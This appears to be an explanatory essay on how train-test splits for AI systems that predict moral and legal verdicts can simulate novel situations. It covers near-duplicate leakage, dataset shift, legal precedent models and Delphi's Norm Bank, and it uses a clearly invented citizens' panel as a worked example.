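# Train-test splits that simulate genuinely novel moral situations

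## Held-out tests for judgments about cases

A train-test split divides a collection of examples into a part that a machine learning system learns from and a part that its developers hold back to test it. Here, the examples are cases, meaning described situations that call for a moral or legal verdict. Each case is labeled with the verdict that a panel, a group of annotators or a court gave, and the system learns to predict that label. Its test accuracy is the share of held-back cases on which its prediction matches the human verdict.

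Held-out tests matter because people can judge only a limited number of cases. A panel that meets for a few weekends may get through a thousand. An assistant with millions of users will meet situations the panel never considered, and it has to extend the panel's verdicts to them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) points out that the space of possible comparisons between options is infinite, so anyone who wants to learn a person's values has to choose a tiny subset to ask about. Held-out cases test how faithfully the system extends people's judgments beyond that subset. They don't test whether those people judged well.

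*Case Repositories* (2023), a proposal by researchers at the University of Washington and an independent attorney, describes a procedure for collecting verdicts. They gather seed cases, which are questions that someone might ask an AI system in a given domain. In workshops, domain experts then help identify the ways such cases differ, a language model generates variations, and members of the public judge the results. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares this work with the common law, the approach is attractive because people can often agree on particular cases even when they would not agree on a principle or what it means. The drawback is that nobody has written down a rule for the next case, so whether the system has learned something that carries over to it has to be tested.

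Projects that gather values from the public without collecting verdicts meet the same difficulty. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three contentious prompts, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Each interview produced a "values card", a short list of what the participant pays attention to when making that kind of choice. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. These judgments produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows, in which each arrow points from one value to another that most participants thought wiser in a particular context. To check whether the values transfer to unseen situations, the researchers mixed cards from a participant's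 own scenario with cards from the other two. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since there were only three scenarios and the software had already picked out the cards most similar to the participant's own value. The researchers expect that the graph may do poorly in situations wildly different from any humans have encountered.

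### An invented panel

This example and its numbers are invented. A citizens' panel judged 1,200 cases in which someone asks an assistant to disclose private information about somebody, and ruled either "disclose" or "withhold" on each. The organisers wrote ten versions of each of 120 seed cases by rewording the case or changing a detail. The ten versions of one seed form a family. The cases are dated from 2023 to 2025.

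The organisers also coded every case for four factors, a factor being a feature that counts for or against a verdict:

- serious harm threatened
- asker has a duty of care
- information already public
- person concerned has refused consent

Each factor is either present or absent, which allows 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

In one family of cases, a neighbour asks a housing office's assistant for the new address of a tenant who has moved out. The tenant told the office not to give it to anyone. The neighbour writes that a man has been at the door threatening to kill her. This version is coded yes for harm and refused consent, and no for duty of care and public information. A second version changes only the names and the city. In a third, the person asking is the tenant's social worker, so duty of care changes to yes, and the panel's verdict may change too.

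### Training, validation and test sets

Textbooks recommend splitting the data into three sets when there is enough of it. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) restates the advice that the model learns from the training set, its developers choose between candidate models on the validation set, and they evaluate the final choice on the test set. A developer might train on 840 of the panel's cases, compare twenty versions of the system on another 120, and test the best version once on the remaining 240.

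The third set is needed because the best of twenty candidates owes part of its lead to luck on the 120 validation cases used to choose it. Its validation score therefore tends to be too high. The 240 test cases played no part in the choice, so that luck does not carry over to them.

Holding out test cases from a small collection leaves few for training, so many researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten folds of 120 cases each, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. They report the average score over the ten rounds. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that using the same rounds both to choose a model and to report its accuracy risks leakage, which is information in training that makes the test easier than the use it is meant to simulate. Researchers face the same problem of how to assign cases to training and testing whether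 they use a single split or folds.

### What the score estimates

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. The statistics behind the trick are short. For a system $f$ and $n$ test cases $x_i$ with verdicts $y_i$, test accuracy is

$$\hat{A}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

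where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The quantity of interest is the probability of a match on a fresh case from some population,

$$A(f) = P\big(f(X) = Y\big).$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a model's error on a test set can stand in for its expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The test cases must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

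Sample size is the easiest of these to check. If the system matches 90% of 240 independent test cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 240}$, or about 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly plus or minus four points. But the panel's cases are not independent, because they come in families of related versions. A system that misreads the housing-office case will probably misread several of its versions. The 240 cases therefore provide less information than 240 unrelated ones would, and the true interval is wider.

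Statisticians often replace independence by a weaker condition, exchangeability. Following the definition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), random variables $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if

$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every permutation $\sigma$, where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". In words, the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy this, but the converse fails. Someone who deals cases at random from the panel's 1,200 without putting them back makes draws that depend on each other, because each one changes what remains in the pile, and yet no order is more likely than another. There is also a theorem of de Finetti's, which *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) cites: an infinite exchangeable sequence is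 a mixture of independent ones. It behaves as if somebody had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every case from it.

A random split divides the panel's cases into training and test sets, which makes the two sets exchangeable by construction. A real user's request next month won't come from the panel's cases, and splitting them at random does nothing to make that request exchangeable with them.

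Statistics on grouped data offers a closer model of that request. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) considers a model trained on children from a sample of classrooms and then used to predict for a child from a classroom outside the sample. The corresponding assumption is hierarchical exchangeability, which means that reordering whole classrooms, or children within a classroom, leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but moving a child to another classroom may change it. If we replace classrooms with families and children with cases, the user's request is a case from a new family. This model still favours the panel, because it assumes that new families come from the same source as the 120 old ones, whereas users may ask about kinds of case that the organisers didn't think of.

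### Accuracy in deployment

The system's deployment distribution is the mix of cases it will meet in use. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) study maps of quantities such as air pollution, but their formulation applies to verdicts with little change. They describe each prediction as a task $t = (x, d)$, where $x$ is the features of the thing to predict and $d$ is its difficulty, in particular its distance from the nearest training example. For the panel, $x$ is the content of a request and $d$ is its distance from the closest request with a known verdict.

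Let $a(t)$ be the probability that the system reaches the panel's verdict on task $t$. The test set contains tasks in proportions $p_{\text{test}}(t)$, and deployment will contain them in proportions $p_{\text{dep}}(t)$. The expected test accuracy and the accuracy in deployment are then

$$A_{\text{test}} = \sum_t p_{\text{test}}(t)\,a(t), \qquad A_{\text{dep}} = \sum_t p_{\text{dep}}(t)\,a(t),$$

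and the gap between them is

$$A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{dep}} = \sum_t \big[p_{\text{test}}(t) - p_{\text{dep}}(t)\big]\,a(t).$$

The gap is zero if the two sets of proportions agree. Otherwise, it is zero only if the system does equally well on all the tasks whose proportions differ or if the differences happen to cancel, and the developer can't count on either. Because $d$ is part of the task, the proportions must match on $d$ as well as on subject matter. A test set can have the right share of requests about addresses and medical records and still give misleading results because its cases are closer to the training cases than users' requests will be.

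Suppose the panel's system reaches the right verdict on 95% of cases that lie near a training case and 70% of those that lie far from all of them, and that 30% of users' requests are near cases. Its accuracy in deployment is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70 = 77.5%. A test made up entirely of near cases would overestimate this by 17.5 points, and one made up entirely of far cases would underestimate it by 7.5. If the test set included both, the developer could weight the near and far results three to seven and recover 77.5%. Weighting can't correct the all-near test because it contains no information about the far cases, so Brenning and Suesse require that the validation tasks cover the whole range of deployment tasks.

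The calculation also assumes that $a(t)$ is the same in both places. Most requests in deployment will never receive a panel verdict, so "the right verdict" there means the one the panel would have given. If opinion has changed since the panel sat, the score will be off even if the proportions match perfectly.

Ecologists have argued for years over splits that make a test too easy or too hard. Linnenbrink and colleagues report an example from a global map of nematode abundance. The R² (the share of variation that the model accounts for) was 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation, which keeps test points away from training points. Spatial cross-validation can also be too strict. In a simulation by Wadoux and colleagues, which Linnenbrink and colleagues reproduced and extended, it severely overstated the error when the training points were scattered at random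 over the area to be mapped. Most predictions in that situation are for places close to a training point, so the test was harder than the model's actual task. Linnenbrink and colleagues conclude that the split should imitate the prediction situation, for instance by matching the distances from test points to training points with the distances from mapped locations to training points.

This seems the right principle for moral cases too, though it is harder to apply. The ecologist has a list of every location on the map before the test begins, but the developer of an assistant has no such list of future requests. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests. They can share nearly every word and still call for opposite verdicts because one mentions a refusal of consent.

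Language model researchers were slow to treat the relation between training and test data as a choice. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, recount that for decades the two sets usually only had to differ, so researchers typically divided the data at random. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Meanwhile, many studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed when the test data differed from the training data in topic, genre or structure. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and concluded that the split determines which form of generalisation an evaluation measures.

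The panel's 1,200 cases could be split in four main ways. A random split assigns each case to training or test by chance, which inflates the score when near duplicates fall on both sides, because the verdict on one nearly gives the verdict on the other. A grouped split keeps each family, norm or topic on one side, so all ten versions of the housing-office case go to either training or the test. A temporal split trains on cases from before a date and tests on later ones, for example training on 2023 and 2024 and testing on 2025. A compositional split includes every factor in training but keeps certain combinations for the test, such as requests in which the asker has a duty of care and the person concerned has refused consent.

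## What makes a moral situation new

The four splits keep different things out of training, so their test cases are new in different senses. Suppose the panel ruled "disclose" on the neighbour's request to the housing office, where the tenant faced a serious threat and had refused consent. A later request can be new relative to that ruling in at least five ways, which the table lists.

| What is new | Example | Statistical counterpart |
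|---|---|---|
| Wording | The neighbour writes the same request in slang | Shift in inputs |
| Instance of a known type | Another neighbour asks about another tenant, who has had threats by letter | None, or a shift in inputs if such requests become more common |
| Combination of known factors | The address is also in a public register, and no earlier case combined that with a threat and a refusal | Missing support for the combination |
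| Factor | The person asking is nine years old, and no earlier asker was a child | Missing support for the factor |
| Verdict | The panel meets again and rules "withhold" on the original request | Shift in the relation of input to verdict |

The last column uses terms from the statistics of dataset shift, in which training data differ from the data in use. Let $x$ be a request and $y$ its verdict. Their joint distribution is $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. In a shift in inputs, or covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Users phrase things differently or ask about other matters, but the panel would judge each request as before. Support is missing where $p_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$ and $p_{\text{dep}}(x) > 0$, which means users send kinds of requests that the training set doesn't contain. In a concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes.

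Weighting can correct a test score for a shift in inputs, but not for missing support, where the training data contain no cases of the relevant kind. On those cases the system has to extrapolate, and its success depends on what it has learned about how factors combine. After a concept shift, in which the panel comes to judge the same cases differently, even a system that had learned the old rulings perfectly would score lower, and evaluators can detect the change only by collecting new verdicts.

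How much support is missing depends on how requests are described. Almost all of next month's requests will be unseen as strings of text, but the four coded factors allow only 16 combinations, and the panel may have judged every one. The codes omit the asker's age, so the nine-year-old's request is coded the same as the neighbour's. If the panel withholds the address from her, an analyst who looks only at the codes will conclude that the panel has changed its mind.

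### Textual and moral similarity

The moral similarity of two cases is only loosely related to the similarity of their texts. Software can quickly measure how far a test case's text is from every training text, but that distance does not reliably show whether the case is morally new.

Social Chemistry is a dataset of short everyday situations. Its labels include the "moral foundation" at stake, a category from a psychological theory that groups moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness and authority. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites two entries from the dataset, one in which somebody kicks a child out of his birthday party and one in which somebody doesn't tell their mother that they smoke weed. The two have almost no words or topics in common, yet both have the label for subverting authority.

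Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict labels of this kind and, for comparison, to tell positive from negative sentiment. As they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, accuracy on held-out sentiment examples climbed towards 100%, but accuracy on Social Chemistry's moral foundations didn't improve. They conclude that a model is likely to get an unseen situation right only if it has trained on a closely similar one. But noisy labels might explain part of the plateau. It isn't obvious that throwing a child out of his own party is a matter of authority rather than unkindness, and if annotators chose between such labels more or less arbitrarily, more data would not help.

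In their other experiment, they fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which means they trained them further, to predict ethical judgments. For each test situation, they drew a sample of training situations and ranked them by how similar they were to it in the model's internal representation, giving more weight to those the model had learned well. In 97% to nearly 100% of the test situations, the model gave more probability to the judgments attached to the more similar half of the sample. People also judge similar cases alike, so this is not a defect in itself, but it becomes one if the model's measure of similarity follows the wording and the morally important difference lies in a detail.

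*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoralExceptQA, a test set of 148 vignettes in which the verdict depends on a detail. Each vignette is about whether someone may break one of three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. The vignettes come from psychology experiments with 403, 360 and 149 participants, all US residents. The experimenters systematically varied whether the act defeats the rule's purpose, who gains from the act and how much, and who suffers.

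In the queueing cases, 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. Fewer than 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front. In the property cases, a stranger wants a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property, and either offers him between $100 and $1 million or threatens to kill his son. Only 3% thought Hank could break the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son. The 54 property vignettes together use just 62 distinct words.

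The researchers invented the pool rule. In some versions it protects the children's art from splashes, and in others it spares them the noise. A girl who lands quietly but makes a big splash defeats the rule's purpose only when it is meant to protect the art. In that case, 32% of participants would let her jump.

Jin and colleagues compared yes-or-no answers from the language models of the time with what most people thought. People favoured breaking the rule in 39% of the vignettes, so a system that always answered no would be right 60.8% of the time. Delphi, trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, reached 61.3%. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, reached 64.4%, and in nearly 99% of its errors it refused an exception that people would allow. In 79% of cases, its explanation cited the rule but left out the circumstances that set the case apart. By comparison, fine-tuned models typically scored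 between 70 and 85% on the test sets of earlier moral datasets.

The researchers also prompted InstructGPT with a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose. Accuracy rose only to 66.1%, which could be chance, since the standard error with 148 vignettes is about four points. F1, a score that falls when a system neglects either verdict, rose from 53.9 to 64.5 because the model allowed more exceptions.

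These scores don't indicate how current models perform, but the error analysis shows how to look for dependence on wording. Jin and colleagues measured whether InstructGPT's predictions were more alike for pairs of vignettes with more similar text. The correlation was 0.19 over the whole set and 0.90 for vignettes about cutting the line to a bathroom. Most MoralExceptQA vignettes are new only as unusual instances of a known type or new combinations of known factors, although Jin and colleagues present the set as a test of completely novel cases. Even judging the pool rule, which nobody had heard of before, requires the familiar weighing of purpose, benefit and harm.

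### Settled and open cases

If text is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to tell whether the training verdicts already decide a case. Common-law courts must follow earlier decisions that apply, so they have the same need. The philosopher John Horty introduced two formal models of how precedents constrain later decisions, the result model and the reason model, and returned to the subject in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025).

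Both models describe a case by its factors, each of which favours one side. Take a precedent with factors $X$ that came out for side $s$. Let $X^{s}$ be the factors that favoured $s$, and $X^{\bar s}$ those that favoured the other side. On the result model, the precedent forces verdict $s$ in a new case with factors $Y$ if

$$X^{s} \subseteq Y^{s} \quad \text{and} \quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}.$$

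A precedent forces the verdict in a new case when the new case contains everything that favored the winning side and nothing against that side that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that all the differences between the two cases make the new one at least as strong for the same outcome. A new case is settled if some precedent forces its verdict, and open otherwise.

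In the panel's list, refused consent favours withholding and the other three factors favour disclosure. The panel ruled "disclose" in the neighbour's case, which had a threat and a refusal. Adding the social worker's duty of care or removing the tenant's refusal strengthens the case for disclosure, so the verdict stays the same. The ruling therefore settles every combination that includes a threat, which is 8 of the 16.

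The nine-year-old's request is open. Her age is presumably a reason to withhold, and the precedent included no such factor, so the second condition fails. But it fails only if someone has added age to the list of factors. With only the original four, the formula returns "settled", which may lead to the wrong answer.

Now suppose the panel also ruled "withhold" where the asker had a duty of care, the tenant had refused consent, and there was neither a threat nor public information. This settles that combination and the one without the duty of care, where the case for sharing is weaker. Together, the two rulings settle ten combinations and leave six open, including a request for information that is already public but that the person concerned refuses to share. A combination can therefore be settled even if the panel never saw it. How demanding a test on held-out combinations is depends on whether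 those combinations are settled or open.

The reason model also includes why one side won the earlier case. If the decision rested on a set of factors $R \subseteq X^{s}$, the first condition becomes $R \subseteq Y^{s}$. Suppose the panel orders disclosure in a case with a threat, public information and a refusal. Under the result model, this decision settles only the four combinations that include both the threat and public information. If the panel explained that the threat alone outweighed the refusal, the reason model settles all eight that include a threat. Organisers who collect reasons along with verdicts can therefore settle more combinations with each case.

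A collection of verdicts can also contradict itself. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one case goes to the plaintiff and another to the defendant, although the second has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant. A third case can then count as settled for both sides. A panel with so many cases to judge will probably produce some pairs like this, and the organisers should look for them before they treat any case as settled. They should also check that yes-or-no factors are good enough, since a factor such as "Hank gains money" would treat $100 and $1 million alike.

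The legal philosopher Grant Lamond offers a reason for letting verdicts carry over in this way. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), he argues that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, not a rule, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, gives an example. A trustee wrongfully gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient to return it even though she acted in good faith. In a later case, the recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The later court may "distinguish" the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ, and let her keep the property. It may not do so merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient did too and relying on this would imply that the first decision was wrong.

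The same holds for the panel's system. It would contradict the panel by withholding the address from the social worker because the tenant refused consent, since the panel had already weighed a refusal against a threat, but not by withholding it from the nine-year-old because of her age.

### When a factor changes sides

The definition assumes that each factor always favours the same side. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies this. He holds that a feature that is a reason for an action in one situation can be irrelevant in another, or even a reason against it. For example, borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if the friend stole it from a library.

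The housing-office case is open to the same objection. The threat favours disclosure if the neighbour wants to warn the tenant, but it becomes the strongest reason to keep her address secret if the person writing might be the man who made the threat. A duty of care can also count against disclosure, for instance when the tenant moved to get away from her carer. If a factor's effect can reverse like this, adding one that usually favours disclosure doesn't guarantee that the new case supports disclosure at least as strongly as the old one.

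The organisers could describe the factors more finely, for example by replacing "serious harm threatened" with "serious harm threatened by someone other than the asker". That removes this reversal, but only because somebody thought of it. Every added factor also doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors give 1,024 combinations, nearly as many as the panel has cases.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can govern reasons even if the same fact favors an act in one case and counts against it in another, because a principle can include the conditions under which a reason holds. If those conditions are few, a system could learn them from cases. Dancy thinks that, given how reasons behave, it would be an accident if anybody could write the conditions down completely, though he doesn't claim that it's impossible.

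A lawyer might answer that whatever reverses a factor is itself a difference between the cases. The neighbour's case didn't involve a carer whom the tenant was trying to escape, so it doesn't settle the new request, which does. This reply protects the definition, but any two real cases differ in countless ways, and if every difference might reverse a factor, earlier cases settle only exact repeats. On Lamond's account, the later court has to judge whether the new fact makes a better case against the earlier outcome than the earlier facts did alone. He acknowledges that this assumes people can make such comparisons, which the legal theorist Larry Alexander has disputed.

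How often factors change sides is partly an empirical question. Dancy himself allows that some features favour one side unless something interferes. Each of the panel's families contains versions that differ in a single detail, so the organisers can count how often adding a factor for disclosure moved the verdict from "disclose" to "withhold". If this happened in one pair out of a hundred, "settled" would be a good enough approximation, but if it happened in one out of five, they would need a better list of factors.

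### Cases of first impression

In law, a case of first impression is one that raises a legal question no binding decision has answered. Unfamiliar facts alone do not make a case one of first impression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most court cases are disputes about who did what, in which the law is agreed, and they create no precedent. In the terms used here, these cases are mostly new instances of a known type.

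Whether a precedent covers a new question can depend on how abstractly one describes the precedent. In one case, someone fell ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though the two had no contract. One could read the decision as being about beverages, things people consume, or anything that can cause injury if made carelessly. A later claim about a defective ladder raises a new question on the narrowest reading but is covered by the precedent on the widest. The panel's organisers face the same choice when they decide whether the neighbour's case is about addresses or about private information in general.

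When no precedent is binding, courts can argue by analogy, though some analogies are stronger than others. The encyclopedia gives the example of a decision that a man who impersonates a woman's husband does not have her valid consent to sex. Whether the decision extends to impersonating a boyfriend depends on its rationale. It does if consent to intimacy is consent to a particular person, but not if the woman's consent was invalid because the deception involved her in adultery. Both rationales fit the decided case equally well, so a court can't tell from the verdict which one to extend.

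*Alignment as Jurisprudence* says that judges and language models share this difficulty. Judges extrapolate from precedents and models from training data, and several extrapolations may fit the past equally well. A judge then chooses between them on grounds such as justice, policy or principle, and relies more on these values the more the new case differs from the old ones. The essay also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who traced the difficulty of regulating the future to "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The panel's organisers showed ignorance of fact when they did not foresee a nine-year-old asker. Even if someone had mentioned her, the members might not have known how to weigh a child's age against a threat to life until they had to decide, which would be indeterminacy of aim.

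A wrong prediction on a settled case means the system has failed to follow the panel's own rulings, whereas on an open case the system may have extended those rulings in a way that they permit but the panel didn't choose. Developers can distinguish these errors by reporting the error rate for each kind of case separately. Once the panel has ruled on an open case, that ruling becomes a precedent and settles others, so adding it to the training set changes which of the remaining test cases are open.

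Verdicts on old cases can change too. Some courts can overrule earlier decisions, and people may turn against a decision before any court does. For centuries the common law held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly saw the rule as archaic and objectionable, and according to the encyclopedia nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together, though the analogy was close. A system trained only on the recorded verdicts would have had no reason to treat this rule differently from rules that courts were still willing to extend.

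## Random splits and near-duplicate cases

A random split assigns each case separately, so it typically puts one or two of the ten versions of the housing-office request in the test set and the rest in the training set. The system may then learn the panel's verdict on the neighbour's request and be tested on the same request with different names and another city. It can get the test case right without having learned anything about threats or refusals.

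### How often a test case has a relative in training

Let $t$ be the share of cases that go to the test and $m$ the number of cases in a family. A case in the test has $m-1$ relatives, and each of them also lands in the test with probability $t$. The case has no relative in training only if all of them do, so

$$P(\text{no relative in training}) = t^{\,m-1}.$$

This is exact if the organisers toss a weighted coin for each case. If they draw exactly 240 of the 1,200 cases instead, the probability is slightly lower, because the test case has already taken one of the 240 places. For $t = 0.2$ the formula gives:

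| Family size | Chance of no relative in training | Average number of relatives in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 7.2 |

With families of ten, the organisers would have to repeat the split tens of thousands of times before they could expect a whole family to land in the test set. A smaller test set makes the problem worse. In ten-fold cross-validation the test fraction $t$ is 0.1, so even when families are pairs, only one test case in ten lacks a relative in training. A separate validation set helps a little because some relatives go there. If training takes 70% of the cases, a test case from a family of $m$ has a $0.3^{m-1}$ chance of having no relative in training, which for families of ten is still only about 2 in 100,000.

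Real collections mix families of different sizes. If half the cases stand alone and half come in pairs, the share of test cases without a relative in training is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. A random split is much less of a problem for such a collection than for the panel's.

Only some of a case's relatives are near duplicates. The version where the tenant's social worker asks for the address belongs to the same family as the neighbour's request, but the panel may have judged it differently. Suppose that only three of each case's nine relatives are so similar to it that their verdicts are nearly enough to predict its own. The chance that none of the three is in the training set is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of test cases would still have a near duplicate in the training set.

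### What near duplicates do to the score

Call a case near if it has a near duplicate in training and far if it doesn't. Let $q$ be the share of near cases, and let $a_{\text{near}}$ and $a_{\text{far}}$ be the system's accuracy on each group. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = q\,a_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{far}}.$$

If the two accuracies are the same in the test as in deployment, the error of the test is

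$$A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{dep}} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{dep}})(a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}}).$$

In the earlier example, accuracy was 95% on near cases and 70% on far ones, and 30% of users' requests were near cases, so accuracy in deployment was 77.5%. A random split of the panel's cases makes $q_{\text{test}}$ practically 1, so measured accuracy is 95%, which is 17.5 percentage points too high. If the panel's cases had come in pairs of near duplicates, $q_{\text{test}}$ would be 0.8 and measured accuracy would be 90%, still 12.5 points too high. Judging more cases of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

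A random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong system. If a second candidate scores 92% on near cases and 80% on far ones, the developer will pick the first, because it scores 95% on the random split and the second scores 92%. In deployment, the second would score 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 80 = 83.6%, six points more than the first. A randomly drawn validation set has the same flaw, so a developer who compares twenty versions on it will tend to select the one that relies most on remembered cases.

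Developers can detect the problem by testing a program that makes no moral judgments. Suppose that in every family, eight versions received one verdict and two received the other. A program that recognises the family from its wording and returns the most common training verdict would match the panel on about 80% of a random test set, but it could only guess on a new family. If the real system scores 82% on the same test, the developer has little evidence that the system has learned how to weigh the factors against each other.

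### How moral datasets acquire relatives

The panel's organisers deliberately created families of related cases, because comparing two cases that differ in one detail shows whether that detail matters. *Case Repositories* also creates families deliberately, using a language model to generate variations on seed cases. In other collections, families are an unintended result of how people wrote and reused the cases.

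Social Chemistry, the dataset mentioned earlier, takes its everyday situations from an advice column, a corpus of short stories and two Reddit forums. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for each situation, each joining a judgment ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). The dataset contains 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations, an average of nearly three per situation. Rules for the same situation can concern different actions, so they aren't necessarily near duplicates, but they share people, places and circumstances.

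Researchers build new datasets from old ones. For Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives, crowdworkers started with a norm from Social Chemistry and wrote a situation, an intention, one action that follows the norm and one that violates it. Anyone who pools the two datasets and splits them at random may put a norm in the training set and a story illustrating it in the test set.

Converting data for a question-answering system multiplies relatives again. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, describe how they did this for Delphi, a language model that they trained to predict people's moral judgments. They drew on Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, a set of short scenarios called ETHICS and a corpus of offensive posts, and named the result the Commonsense Norm Bank. A single rule of thumb could enter it in several forms:

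- the action alone, such as changing plans if there's a good reason
- the same action as a question
- the action together with the situation that prompted it
- that longer description as a question
- the rule as a statement for Delphi to accept
- the rule with its judgment reversed, for Delphi to reject

The answer to one of these usually determines the answers to the others. If it's okay to turn down trips, then the answer to "it's wrong to turn down trips" is no. Delphi's builders also varied grammar, punctuation and capitalization so that it could handle untidy input. They obtained about 1.45 million examples from Social Chemistry alone, or 14 per situation in the original dataset.

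### Delphi's held-out score

The Norm Bank has 1,670,620 examples, of which 83% are for training and the rest are divided almost equally between validation and test. If the builders had split the finished examples at random, practically every test example from Social Chemistry would have had related examples in the training set.

The published counts indicate that the builders didn't split the whole pool at random. A random split would have put about 8% of each source in the test set, but 16% of the ETHICS examples are in it. The builders probably kept the divisions that the source datasets came with. The counts also suggest that they divided the source items before writing out the variants, since a random split of the variants would be unlikely to give counts that are all divisible by the number of variants per item. Each Moral Stories narrative yields 12 examples, from two actions in six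 forms, and the training, validation and test counts (120,000, 12,000 and 12,000) are all divisible by 12. The free-form examples from Social Chemistry come in four forms, and their counts (810,448, 80,800 and 80,372) are all divisible by four. ETHICS has two forms, and its counts are all even.

This is an inference from arithmetic, since Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they kept related examples together. Leakage is also still possible in two ways. Rules written for the same situation may have been split between training and test, which we can't determine from the counts. Dividing Social Chemistry and Moral Stories separately also allows a norm to be in training while its story is in the test. If the two divisions are unrelated, this would happen to roughly 83% of the test stories whose norms are in the Norm Bank. In one story, Mike has failed a big test and goes to a boxing gym to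 hit heavy bags. A training rule that it's good to find harmless ways of letting out frustration would nearly give away the verdict.

Delphi's headline score of 92.8% depends on what counts as a match. It averages two human evaluations, in which crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's answers were plausible, with 1,000 answers in each of two question formats. When Delphi had to classify test examples as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual), it matched the label 79.6% of the time. Merging good with discretionary raised this to 92.7%. When it had to accept or reject statements, it matched the label 98.1% of the time. Leakage might contribute to that last figure, but so might the way the builders made the false statements, because reversing a judgment often produces something nobody would say, such as that it is rude to protect other people's feelings.

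*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports a later experiment that helps bound the effect of relatives by training on different fractions of the Norm Bank. The model reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, and 93.2% with the full set. If the 0.1% sample was random, a test example from a family of 14 had at most a 1.3% chance of having a relative in it, so the 86.9% is almost entirely a score on far cases. Provided that more training doesn't make the model worse at far cases, relatives can account for at most the 6.3-point gain, and some of that gain presumably comes from real learning.

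So the gap between near and far cases seems much smaller in the Norm Bank than the 25 points assumed for the panel. Many Norm Bank examples are easy for a model that can roughly predict which acts people disapprove of. Delphi might still do worse elsewhere, because its test cases come from the same sources as its training cases and are written in the same style.

### Delphi on harder cases

Several tests of Delphi used situations from outside the Norm Bank. For the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by starting from a simple act and adding or changing the context. Mowing the lawn late at night, for instance, becomes acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi got 88.7% right, while GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, got 72.6% with 30 examples in its prompt. According to the journal version, whenever extra context shifted people's judgments,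 Delphi's shifted in the same direction. A program that copied the verdict from the most similarly worded example would not have done this.

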